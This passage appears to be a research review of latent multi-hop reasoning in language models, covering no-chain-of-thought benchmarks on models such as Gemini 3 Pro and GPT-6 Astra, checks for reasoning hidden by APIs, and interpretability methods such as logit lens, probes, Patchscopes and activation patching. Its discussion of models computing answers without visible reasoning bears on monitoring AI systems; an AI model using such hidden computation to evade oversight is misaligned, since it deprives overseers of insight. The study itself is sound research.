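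### Whether filler still means one forward pass

The headline figure of 60% for Gemini in Greenblatt's January post is for a single forward pass with fixed, irrelevant tokens at the end of the input. One reader commented that they had at first taken it to mean an answer without any extra tokens. Greenblatt replied that he led with this figure because he thinks it is more relevant to safety than the one without extra tokens, since a model in actual use will usually have some tokens it can use for computation.

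Greenblatt is right if a forward pass means one run of the input through all the layers, because the filler is part of the input and the model doesn't choose any of it. Unlike a written CoT, the filler can't carry intermediate results. But it does add computation, so scores with and without filler measure slightly different things. The score without filler shows what a model can do by the time the question ends, while the score with filler comes closer to showing what the same number of layers can do with ample space.

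Models can also write the filler themselves, but each token then takes a new forward pass, so the phrase "one forward pass" is no longer literally accurate. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a later model, to write dots or count before answering systems of equations. It complied in 71% of attempts, and on those its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and 45.8% with counting. The filler was the same whatever the equations were, so it still carried no intermediate result from the top of the network back to the bottom.

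### Adding recalled numbers

Greenblatt also tested questions that need several facts but no chain. The model has to add the answers to N single-hop questions, for example Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades to the Holy Land. Neither fact depends on the other, so the model can look both up in the same layers, and only the addition has to happen later.

Models did better at adding N answers than at answering N-hop questions, though Greenblatt had expected a bigger difference. With filler and six numbers to add, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total on 75% of the questions, where the median total was 288. On sums of two facts, it was exactly right 89.0% of the time with filler and 86.7% without. Its two-hop scores were 60% with filler and 46% without. The two sets draw on somewhat different facts, so the difference of 30 to 40 points only roughly measures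 the accuracy lost when the second lookup depends on the result of the first.

These sums go back to January 2023, when Leo Gao, an AI researcher, predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a CoT. He set up two questions on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts. The easier one was whether a model could add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168) by 2026. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

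The harder question is which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). This adds a lookup that can't begin until the sum is ready. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. On a set of questions with this structure, Gemini scored 36.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3%. The original question was somewhat easier than the average one in the set, partly because the number of faces on a cube is common knowledge.

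Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to "yes", though for the harder question this requires some leniency about the prompt. Gao had specified temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, but at that setting Gemini always reasoned when given Greenblatt's prompt, which invalidated the attempt. At temperature 0.3, Gemini was right in all 8 of the attempts where it didn't reason. Not all bettors were persuaded, and one of Gao's markets still stood at 68% in September 2026.

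### GPT-6 Astra

That month Rohan Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of which he made up himself. He instructed the models to give the final answer as their first token. He ran most prompts 20 times on each model and two of them 50 times, for 540 answers per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

Four of his questions are versions of the same question, each more complex than the last. In the simplest, the model has to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his last name, and give the element with that atomic number. The other three replace "Belgrade" with increasingly long descriptions of the city.

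| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Even the first version needs three steps: find the inventor, count the letters and name the element. Each row below adds one more. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. He warns that the hop counts in his charts may be off by one. On another question, which identifies a physicist by the first three letters of a grain's name, Astra was right every time and Sol never was. Both models failed completely at decoding a cipher from one worked example.

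Subramani calls his test unsystematic. It also runs one question 20 times, which shows how consistently a model answers that question, not how it would do on 20 different ones. Surnames vary little in length, so the airport questions have few plausible answers, and a guess could do much better than on Greenblatt's set. Guessing can't explain why scores differ across the four versions, though, because they all have the same answer. A model that always guessed the same answer would score the same on every version, but Astra's score falls from 100% to 20%. The drop from 70% to 62%, taken alone, could be due to chance.

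A model might also skip a step, since many texts mention, for example, Ulm together with the Danube. Subramani accepts that Astra may answer some questions without going through every step. He thinks it unlikely that Astra saw whole questions in training, because he made up many of them himself. He left the worked solutions out of the version he posted on LessWrong so that later models wouldn't train on them.

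Another test from September 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes 1,000 questions in which the model follows chains of up to ten hops through a table in the prompt. Astra answered all of them correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly. The result shows that Astra can take many sequential steps in one forward pass, but because the questions need no recall, it doesn't show that Astra can retrieve ten facts from memory one after another.

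Subramani suspects that Astra's reported recurrent depth explains the jump. A second pass through the same layers would give the model another chance to look up a fact stored in its early layers, whereas an ordinary model of equal depth would need a second copy of that fact in its later layers. Astra could therefore be much better at chaining facts even if its total depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* also quotes this factor-of-two figure, which comes from OpenAI's chief scientist.

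Research on small models gives some support for this. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) found that on many synthetic reasoning problems, a model with k layers, run L times, nearly matched an ordinary model with kL layers. But that result equally supports the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka's view that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as extra layers or a bigger model would. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to greater intelligence and denies that recurrence is the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers also said they had limited how far the model uses the technique. Only OpenAI can settle the matter, by running Astra with different numbers of repetitions and comparing its scores.

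### Checking for hidden reasoning

All these scores measure latent reasoning only if the model wrote out no reasoning before it answered. Outsiders can't verify this directly for closed models, because they see only what the company's API returns. If a model wrote out the bridge entity in a reasoning trace that the API left out, the test would count an ordinary CoT answer as latent reasoning.

The problem is most serious for Gemini 3 Pro, because Google gives users no way to switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt used the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, and wrote the beginning of its reply so that it would continue straight to the answer. He also put 20 worked examples in every prompt, which made it reason much less often. He marked any response that still came back with reasoning as wrong. Gemini may still have reasoned in some cases without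 OpenRouter passing the reasoning on.

His best evidence against this is the four-hop score. If Gemini used hidden reasoning on a fraction f of the questions, and did as well on those as Opus 4.5 does with reasoning (over 95% at every length), its four-hop score would be at least 0.95f. The actual score was near chance, so f can't have been more than a few percent, which is far too little to produce 46% on two hops. The calculation assumes that hidden reasoning would be about as common on long questions as on short ones, so it would fail if Gemini reasoned only when a few words of reasoning were enough.

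Greenblatt also limited responses to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for useful reasoning. When he raised the limit substantially, the scores barely changed, though hidden reasoning should have benefited from the extra room. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that something of this kind had significantly inflated Gemini's scores.

His method could also have made the scores too low. Gemini rarely has to continue a reply that someone else has started, and it may answer worse when it does. He also marked every response containing reasoning as wrong, which lowers the score when a prompt provokes reasoning. Some amounts of filler and numbers of repeats provoked reasoning so often that Greenblatt left the Gemini models out of his graph of how those settings affect accuracy.

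Subramani's evidence that Astra answered without reasoning first is that the API reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer, the output contained no reasoning, and Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong. The token count comes from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can audit it. The *Time Horizon* post also reports zero reasoning tokens across 71,000 answers, but that count comes from OpenAI too. Astra's errors are more independent evidence, because if it had used hidden reasoning on most attempts, it should have scored higher than 20% on the version of the airport question that starts from Einstein.

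Even without hidden reasoning, how a provider runs a model can change its score. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, the model that scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler scored 99.3% on the same problems through OpenRouter. Researchers avoid most of these doubts by running an open model on their own machines, where they can see every token it produces. Brauer and colleagues did this with compressed versions of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and the gains from filler persisted.

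## Reading the bridge entity from hidden states

Running an open model locally also gives researchers access to its hidden states, so they can look for the bridge entity there instead of inferring from the answer whether the model found it. In DeepSeek V3, a hidden state consists of about 7,000 unlabelled numbers, so researchers need a way to tell whether they represent an entity such as John Lennon. They mostly use the logit lens, trained probes or a method called Patchscopes.

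### Three ways to read a hidden state

To predict the next token, a model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early, to the hidden state x(i, ℓ) of token i after layer ℓ:

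p(i, ℓ) = softmax(W x(i, ℓ))

If "John" ranks near the top at the token "Imagine" after layer 15, the hidden state already points towards Lennon's name. The logit lens needs no training, but its output is single tokens, so "John" could equally refer to John Wayne. It also assumes that the middle layers encode words the same way as the last layer. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the logit lens's accuracy drops substantially in early layers. The tuned lens, a variant, first learns a correction for each layer.

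A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels. To find the performer of a song, the probe would learn a vector w and an offset b for each possible name, then pick the name with the highest value of w · x + b, where x is the hidden state. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer to pick the right option in multiple-choice questions. They scored it on questions held out from training and compared it with always choosing the most common option. They warn that if a probe can't beat this baseline, the information may still be present in a form that this probe can't reliably read at that token.

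*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) applies the method to chains of facts in models that run their layers repeatedly. It describes a separate probe for every layer, repetition, hop and token position, with 80% of the chains used for training. The vocabulary has only 217 tokens, but for real people and places, researchers would need labelled examples of every name the probe might have to recognise.

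Patchscopes uses the language model itself as the decoder. Biran and colleagues first run the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state of the token "Imagine" after a chosen layer. They then run a second prompt, which briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, "x". At some layer in this run, they replace the hidden state of "x" with the saved one and let the model continue writing. If it writes about John Lennon, they count the saved state as encoding him.

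The second prompt never mentions the song, so any details about the song in the output must come from the saved state. Patchscopes can also produce whole names and works in early layers. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues followed the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers, the descriptions moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. They point out that the logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes in which researchers insert the state after the last layer.

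That further processing is also the method's main weakness, because the later layers can add information that the saved state did not contain. Suppose the state identifies only the song. The second prompt invites a description, so the model might write "Imagine is a song by John Lennon", and a scoring rule that accepted the name anywhere in the text would count the bridge entity as found. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded from the state with the help of later computation.

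### Recall of the bridge entity in Llama 2

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens in their first study of two-hop questions, in 2024. They wrote 45,595 pairs of prompts covering 52 combinations of relations, and ran them on the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

They measured internal recall as the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name at the last token of the description, such as "the singer of 'Superstition'". The score means little alone because some names are more common than others, so they compared each prompt with an altered one. They changed either the song, to "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model works out whom the description refers to, Stevie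 Wonder should score higher in the original prompt, which would happen half the time by chance.

To test the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder brings the two-hop answer closer to what the model says about his mother when asked directly. They measured closeness with a consistency score:

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's next-token probabilities for the direct prompt and the two-hop prompt, and H is cross-entropy, which is lower when the two sets of probabilities agree. This works even if the model has the mother's name wrong, because a model that composes facts should give the same wrong name both times. Yang and colleagues then moved the hidden state by a tiny amount α in the direction that raises recall fastest, and checked whether consistency rose:

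x̂(α) = x + α ∇ recall(x)

| How often | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher with the right song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| Recall is higher with the right relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Raising recall makes the answer more consistent | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Each figure comes from the layer where the rate was highest. The evidence for the first hop is stronger overall and grows with model size, especially between 13 and 70 billion parameters, while the evidence for the second hop is moderate and doesn't grow. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why Press and colleagues found that larger models did not have a smaller compositionality gap.

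The test that changes the relation is the stricter check on the first hop, because a model that merely associates "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder would pass the test that changes the song, regardless of what the prompt asked about the song.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, both hops succeeded together in up to 46% of prompts, against a chance rate of 25%. But if the hops succeeded independently, at rates of 71% and 64%, they would still succeed together about 45% of the time. The joint figure therefore adds little evidence that the model connects the two hops.

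Results also vary widely by question type, which can't be seen in the averages. For prompts that ask for the president of the country with a given anthem, recall of the country was higher with the right song in 92–100% of cases (the first hop), and raising recall improved consistency in 82–89% (the second hop). For the largest model, 34 of the 52 question types exceeded 80% on the first hop, but only 5 did on the second.

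These percentages count how often a score moved in the right direction, however slightly, so 61% doesn't mean that 61% of answers depend on the bridge entity. The 71% figure for the 7-billion-parameter model is also a problem because it comes from the last layer, where the measure is the model's probability of writing "Stevie" as the next word, and no later token can attend to that layer's output. Yang and colleagues think their results could still understate latent reasoning, because they looked at one layer at a time and the information may take other routes.

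### Decoding rates on answered and failed questions

If models succeed when they find the bridge entity and fail when they don't, the bridge entity should be much easier to decode on questions they answer correctly. Biran and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes on six models, comparing questions each model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts (172 to 656 questions per group). They looked for the bridge entity at the end of the first hop (the token "Imagine") and for the answer at the last token of the prompt.

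| Model | Bridge entity found: answered | Bridge entity found: failed | Answer found: answered | Answer found: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 73% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 71% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 86% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 77% | 52% |

Averaged over the six models, Patchscopes found the bridge entity only 5 percentage points more often on questions the model answered correctly than on those it didn't, and in three of the models the difference was practically zero. For the final answer, the average difference was 29 points. Finding the bridge entity in a hidden state is therefore a weak predictor of whether the model will answer correctly, and many failures seem to happen after the first hop.

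When the bridge entity appears may matter more than whether it appears. In Llama 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. This fits the idea that a late first hop leaves too few useful layers for the second. Biran and colleagues tested that idea by moving hidden states from later layers back to earlier ones. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

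Patchscopes also found no bridge entity in 25–54% of correctly answered questions. The models may have used shortcuts on these, or the decoder may have missed an entity that was there. On a third to two thirds of the failed questions, Patchscopes found the right answer in a hidden state although the model didn't give it (last column of the table). The answer may have been present but the model ranked another candidate higher, or the layers after the insertion may have done the missing lookup, in which case the original hidden state didn't contain the answer.

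The procedure also offers many chances of a hit, because one mention of the right entity is enough. Biran and colleagues insert the state from every layer into every layer and sample three continuations each time, which comes to 3,072 continuations per token in a model with 32 layers.

Decoding does track performance more closely across question types. Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B on SOCRATES questions and found the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Models also do better on questions whose bridge entity is a country. In the looped models, more repetitions let the probes read entities further along the chain, and accuracy on longer chains rose in a similar pattern.

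### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

The hop-aligned hypothesis predicts that the bridge entity becomes decodable at an earlier layer than the answer that depends on it. Liu and colleagues tested this on *MQuAKE* questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They used the same Patchscopes set-up as Biran and colleagues to record the earliest layer at which each entity could be decoded. Bridge entities were often decodable. The table gives the average earliest layer for the first bridge entity, read at the last token of the subject, and for the final answer, read at the last token of the question.

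| Model | Hops | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

When Llama 3 processes four-hop questions, the answer appears at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. If these readings are right, the answer was available before the model had finished the first hop.

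On average, the answer comes before the first bridge entity only in Llama 3 on four-hop questions. On three-hop questions, it comes before the second bridge entity. Liu and colleagues report no inversion on two-hop questions, but this holds only for the averages. Among the 258 two-hop questions where Patchscopes found both the bridge entity and the answer in Llama 3, the answer came first in 37%. The share rose to 46% on three-hop questions and 70% on four-hop questions, though the last figure is based on only 116 questions.

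Noise is a serious concern with Patchscopes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce random text from early layers, and that this text often contains common names, such as those of countries and cities, which may match the right entity by coincidence. Recording the earliest match makes the problem worse, because a single chance match at layer 2 outweighs a consistent signal that starts at layer 10.

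They therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of continuations least similar to the original question. Filtering across the whole dataset moved the answer on four-hop questions from layer 4.24 to 5.76 and the bridge entity from 5.61 to 5.93, leaving a gap of 0.17 layers. Filtering within each question instead left a gap of about 0.8 layers. At the subject token, the dataset-wide filter moved the first appearance of the final answer from layer 4.64 to 10.26, so many of the early matches there were probably coincidences.

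However, noise can't easily explain the 70% figure for four-hop questions. If both entities appeared only by chance, and equally often, the answer would come first in at most half of the questions. That figure could arise by chance only if the final answers were considerably more likely to appear than the bridge entities.

### Recall and extraction

Liu and colleagues explain inversion by extending the account of Geva and colleagues, in which early layers recall many facts about a subject and later attention extracts the relevant one. In their version, the model recalls facts not only from layer to layer at one token but also from token to token, as the context grows. By the end of the Imagine question, the text so far includes "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine", which might be enough to bring up Yoko Ono before the model has settled on Lennon. They describe the final answer as the combined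 result of several routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(hop-by-hop route) × P(every hop succeeds) + P(direct route) × P(answer by direct recall) + other routes

On this view, retrieving the bridge entity and then the answer is only the most probable route, and shortcuts are cases where direct recall determines the answer. The account can fit almost any order of appearance, so it needs evidence beyond decoding.

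Liu and colleagues looked for that support with an intervention. They ran the question normally, ran it again with random noise added to the subject, and then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one. They measured how much each copied activation lowered the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-J, copying early-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered it more than copying those at the subject, and the drop grew with the number of hops. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that early recall at the end of the question works like an intuition, biasing the model's choice of answer. In Llama 3, the same intervention had a much weaker effect at the last tokens than at the subject.

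The two halves of the argument therefore come from different models. In Llama 3, the answer appears on average before the first bridge entity, but the early states at the end of the question have little influence. The corresponding states in GPT-J do have influence, but its answer appears on average after the first bridge entity. Even in GPT-J, the test shows only that those states carry something useful about the subject, not that they hold an early guess at the answer.

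Liu and colleagues also examined questions that the model got wrong even though it had learned every fact needed. Entities from later hops were harder to decode on these questions than on those it answered correctly, especially in the early layers at the last token. In the deep layers, the right answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities. They conclude that the early layers recall too little about the later hops and that attention in the deeper layers then fails to bring out the answer. Both faults are plausible, but when a model doesn't give the right answer, that answer will usually be harder to decode whatever the reason. The pattern therefore can't separate this diagnosis from Biran and colleagues' explanation that the first hop finishes too late.

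### Intermediate values at filler tokens

Filler tokens make intermediate results easier to observe, because they spread the computation over more positions. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to every filler position while DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. With ten dots as filler, the first number was most readable at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

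The two numbers don't depend on each other, so this isn't a two-hop chain. The questions about the last letter of a capital city or a chemical element are closer to one, with the city or element as the bridge entity. For these, Brauer and colleagues subtracted each token's average score across questions, then added up its scores over all filler positions and the upper half of the layers. The bridge entity was among the top two words for 67% of the questions DeepSeek answered correctly and 62% of those Kimi K2 answered correctly. They accepted matches in Chinese or English because both models often represent concepts in Chinese.

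They also gave the top 50 tokens, without the question, to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked it what the first model had been working out. Sonnet named the right city or element in over 90% of cases. On the two-number sums, using Sonnet raised recovery of both numbers in DeepSeek from 35% to 82%.

Part of that increase comes from Sonnet's own knowledge. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two correct numbers in the list with random ones, Sonnet still named both correct numbers 39% of the time, presumably because the list also contained the names of the elements. The rates without Sonnet are therefore the better measure of what the logit lens finds, though they miss anything that doesn't correspond to a token in the vocabulary.

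Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the lens reads. They took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two composers died. They then copied the key-value cache (the stored data that later tokens attend to) at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question rose from 96th to 11th place in the second run's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On the two-number sums with 50 dots, they copied only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable. This produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region, while the other 41 positions had little influence.

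The logit lens was therefore reading information that the model used for these sums. Brauer and colleagues ran the transplants on sums and systems of equations, so the result may not hold for the cities and elements in the letter questions.

### What a probe may add

A trained probe can succeed without any latent reasoning in the language model if the probe itself has learned the fact. Suppose its training data includes a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", and its test data asks for the birthplace of the performer of "Imagine". The hidden state identifies the song in both cases, so the probe could learn from its training labels to associate the song with John Lennon, even if the language model never made the connection.

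Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Researchers train the same kind of probe on labels that they have assigned at random but kept consistent. For the bridge entity, they might label every question about "Imagine" with Dolly Parton. Since the language model has no reason to link the two, a probe that learns this label must be memorising it. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

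selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on grammar by assigning each distinct word a random part of speech. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks, because hidden states may themselves hold the information needed to solve them. A state that identifies a word, for example, also identifies whatever random label goes with that word. A prompt-based probe scored 74% on random parts of speech, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it would be the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The objection matters less for two-hop questions, where researchers want to detect probes that work from the identity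 of the song. They can also avoid much of the problem by testing the probe only on songs absent from its training data.

Random labels can be adapted to test for other confounds. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of thought will lead to a correct answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions in the chain, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Control probes trained on labels shuffled within each position scored clearly lower than the real probes, so the real probes had learned something beyond position.

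Untrained decoders such as Patchscopes can't memorise labels, but their output can draw on facts the decoding model learned in its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some standard tests, a model asked to describe hidden states did just as well when given only the original text. Any model that has learned who performed "Imagine" can produce "John Lennon" from the text "the performer of Imagine". A correct description is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state represented Lennon.

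Untrained decoders can also miss much of the information in hidden states. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) describes small trained adapters that help a model describe its own hidden states, including bridge entities in two-hop questions. In a test of identifying Wikipedia topics from vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B, the best adapter ranked the right topic first 52.6% of the time, compared with 0.02% for an untrained method. Training makes the decoder far more sensitive but brings back the risk that some answers come from what the decoder has learned rather than from the hidden states.

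Even with better decoding, a bridge entity may be readable only because the model associates it with the subject. Early layers recall many facts about a subject, so John Lennon may be readable at "Imagine" even when the question asks only for the year the song came out. Yang and colleagues tested for this by changing the relation but keeping the song. In 37% of prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 recalled the bridge entity no more strongly with the right relation than with the wrong one, even at its best layer.

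## Testing whether the bridge entity is used

A model can hold information in its hidden states that plays no part in its output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. For one of the short passages they tested, written in Spanish, they could decode the word "Spanish" from the model's hidden states about equally well whether it had to continue the passage or name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. When they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

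A decoder alone would not have revealed this difference, and it would not show whether a model that represents John Lennon at the token "Imagine" uses that representation to reach Yoko Ono.

### Patching one bridge entity over another

Activation patching needs a second question with a different bridge entity. "The spouse of the performer of Halo is" has the same form as the Imagine question, but the performer is Beyoncé and the answer is Jay-Z. A researcher would proceed as follows:

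1. Run the Halo question and save the hidden state of the token "Halo" after, say, layer 15.
2. Run the Imagine question and note the probabilities of "Yoko Ono" and "Jay-Z".
3. Run the Imagine question again, but replace the hidden state of "Imagine" after layer 15 with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run and compare the new probabilities with those from step 2.

If the answer changes to Jay-Z, the model was using information stored at that token and layer, but not necessarily the performer's identity. The saved state also identifies the song, so a model that had memorised a direct link from "Halo" to Jay-Z would give the same result.

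A more specific test swaps only the part of the model's state that represents the bridge entity. The researcher removes a vector for Lennon, adds one for Beyoncé, and leaves the information about the song "Imagine" in place. A model relying on a memorised link from the song to Yoko Ono would still answer "Yoko Ono", so if the answer changes to "Jay-Z", this suggests that it depends on the performer.

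Changing a model's answer to the one implied by a different intermediate value is stronger evidence that the model uses that value than merely making the answer wrong, since almost any damage to a hidden state can cause an error. Brauer and colleagues saw both effects when they tested DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations with filler tokens. They took 409 pairs of problems that differed in the value of an intermediate variable and copied the stored data at the filler positions from one run into the other. This changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but the new answer was the one that followed from the copied value in only 6.4%. That answer rose from 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking, so the filler positions carried the value even though it rarely determined the model's answer.

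A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret. The information about Lennon may already have reached the last token by layer 15, so that changing the state at "Imagine" comes too late. The model may also have another way to compute the answer.

### Blocking the path from the first entity

Biran and colleagues also intervened in the six open models whose hidden states they had decoded. These models have 32 to 80 layers. The researchers had built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, choosing the bridge entities with the most statements in the database. Their filter for guesses, which Yang and colleagues later borrowed, left about 70,000 to 74,000 questions per model.

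They decoded the bridge entity at the token "Imagine" in the early layers and the answer at the last token in later ones. To test whether information has to travel between the two tokens, they blocked the last token's attention to "Imagine" by setting the attention scores to −∞, which makes the weights zero after the softmax. They did this in seven consecutive layers at a time, because information usually moves over several layers. If the model no longer gave the right answer, they counted those layers as carrying critical information.

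They then combined this test with two decoding methods. At least one of the three detected information reaching the last token in 78–97% of correctly answered questions and 71–95% of failed ones.

These high rates are weak evidence that the model uses the bridge entity. A model that goes straight from the song to Yoko Ono must still get the song's identity to the last token, so blocking the path would break its answer too. The timing is more informative. The table gives the average layer at which the bridge entity first became decodable at the first entity's last token, and the average layer at which any of the three methods first detected information moving.

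| Model | Answered: bridge entity appears | Answered: information moves | Failed: bridge entity appears | Failed: information moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 12.8 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 15.5 | 7.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.1 | 29.2 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 11.2 | 6.3 | 9.3 |

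In all six models, the bridge entity appears before information moves to the last token when the model answers correctly. When the model fails, the order is reversed in three of the four Llama models. Information that reaches the last token before the model has identified Lennon would come from an unfinished first hop, which could explain the failure.

However, Biran and colleagues used a looser test on failed questions. The model had already answered these incorrectly, so they couldn't test whether it lost the correct answer, and they counted any change in the generated text instead. A looser test will tend to detect movement at earlier layers even if the model processes both groups of questions in the same way.

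In some models, the order in which the bridge entity and the answer appear at the last token also fits the two-step account poorly. If the model looks up Lennon's spouse there, Lennon should appear at that token before Yoko Ono does. In three of the six models, the answer appeared first on average, even on questions the models answered correctly. In Llama 3 70B, the answer appeared at layer 30.7 on average and the bridge entity at layer 35.2. Each average covers only the questions where decoding succeeded, 86% for the answer and 46% for the bridge entity, so the two averages come from different sets of questions.

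### Erasing the bridge entity

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, targeted the bridge entity more directly. They studied Llama 2 7B and the smaller OpenAlpaca 3B on questions from *MQuAKE*. At the last token, the logit lens showed the bridge entity peaking in the middle layers of Llama 2, on average earlier than the answer. They then edited the hidden state so that the tokens of the bridge entity's name would drop to the lowest score in the vocabulary while all other tokens kept their scores:

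x* = x + W⁺(v* − v)

Here x is the original hidden state, v holds its logit lens scores, v* holds the desired scores, and W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the output matrix W. They measured how much each edit lowered the probability of the right answer. They concluded from the effect in the middle layers that the bridge entity plays a causal role.

The edit is less precise than this description suggests. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but each hidden state in the 7-billion-parameter version has 4,096 numbers, so for most lists of 32,000 scores, no hidden state produces them exactly. The formula finds the closest fit, which also changes the scores of other tokens, perhaps including the answer's. Pushing Lennon's name to the bottom of the ranking also does more than remove information about him, since a state with no such information wouldn't normally rank him last.

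### Swapping Texas for California

Swapping in another bridge entity avoids much of this ambiguity, because a model that uses the bridge entity should then change its answer to a particular new one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. The model completes their prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin", and the bridge entity is Texas.

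To find what represents Texas inside the model, the researchers trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the neurons in the MLP layers. Each feature is active on relatively few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they traced how the active features affect one another and the output, then removed the less important features and links to produce what they call an attribution graph.

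In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these lead to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin.

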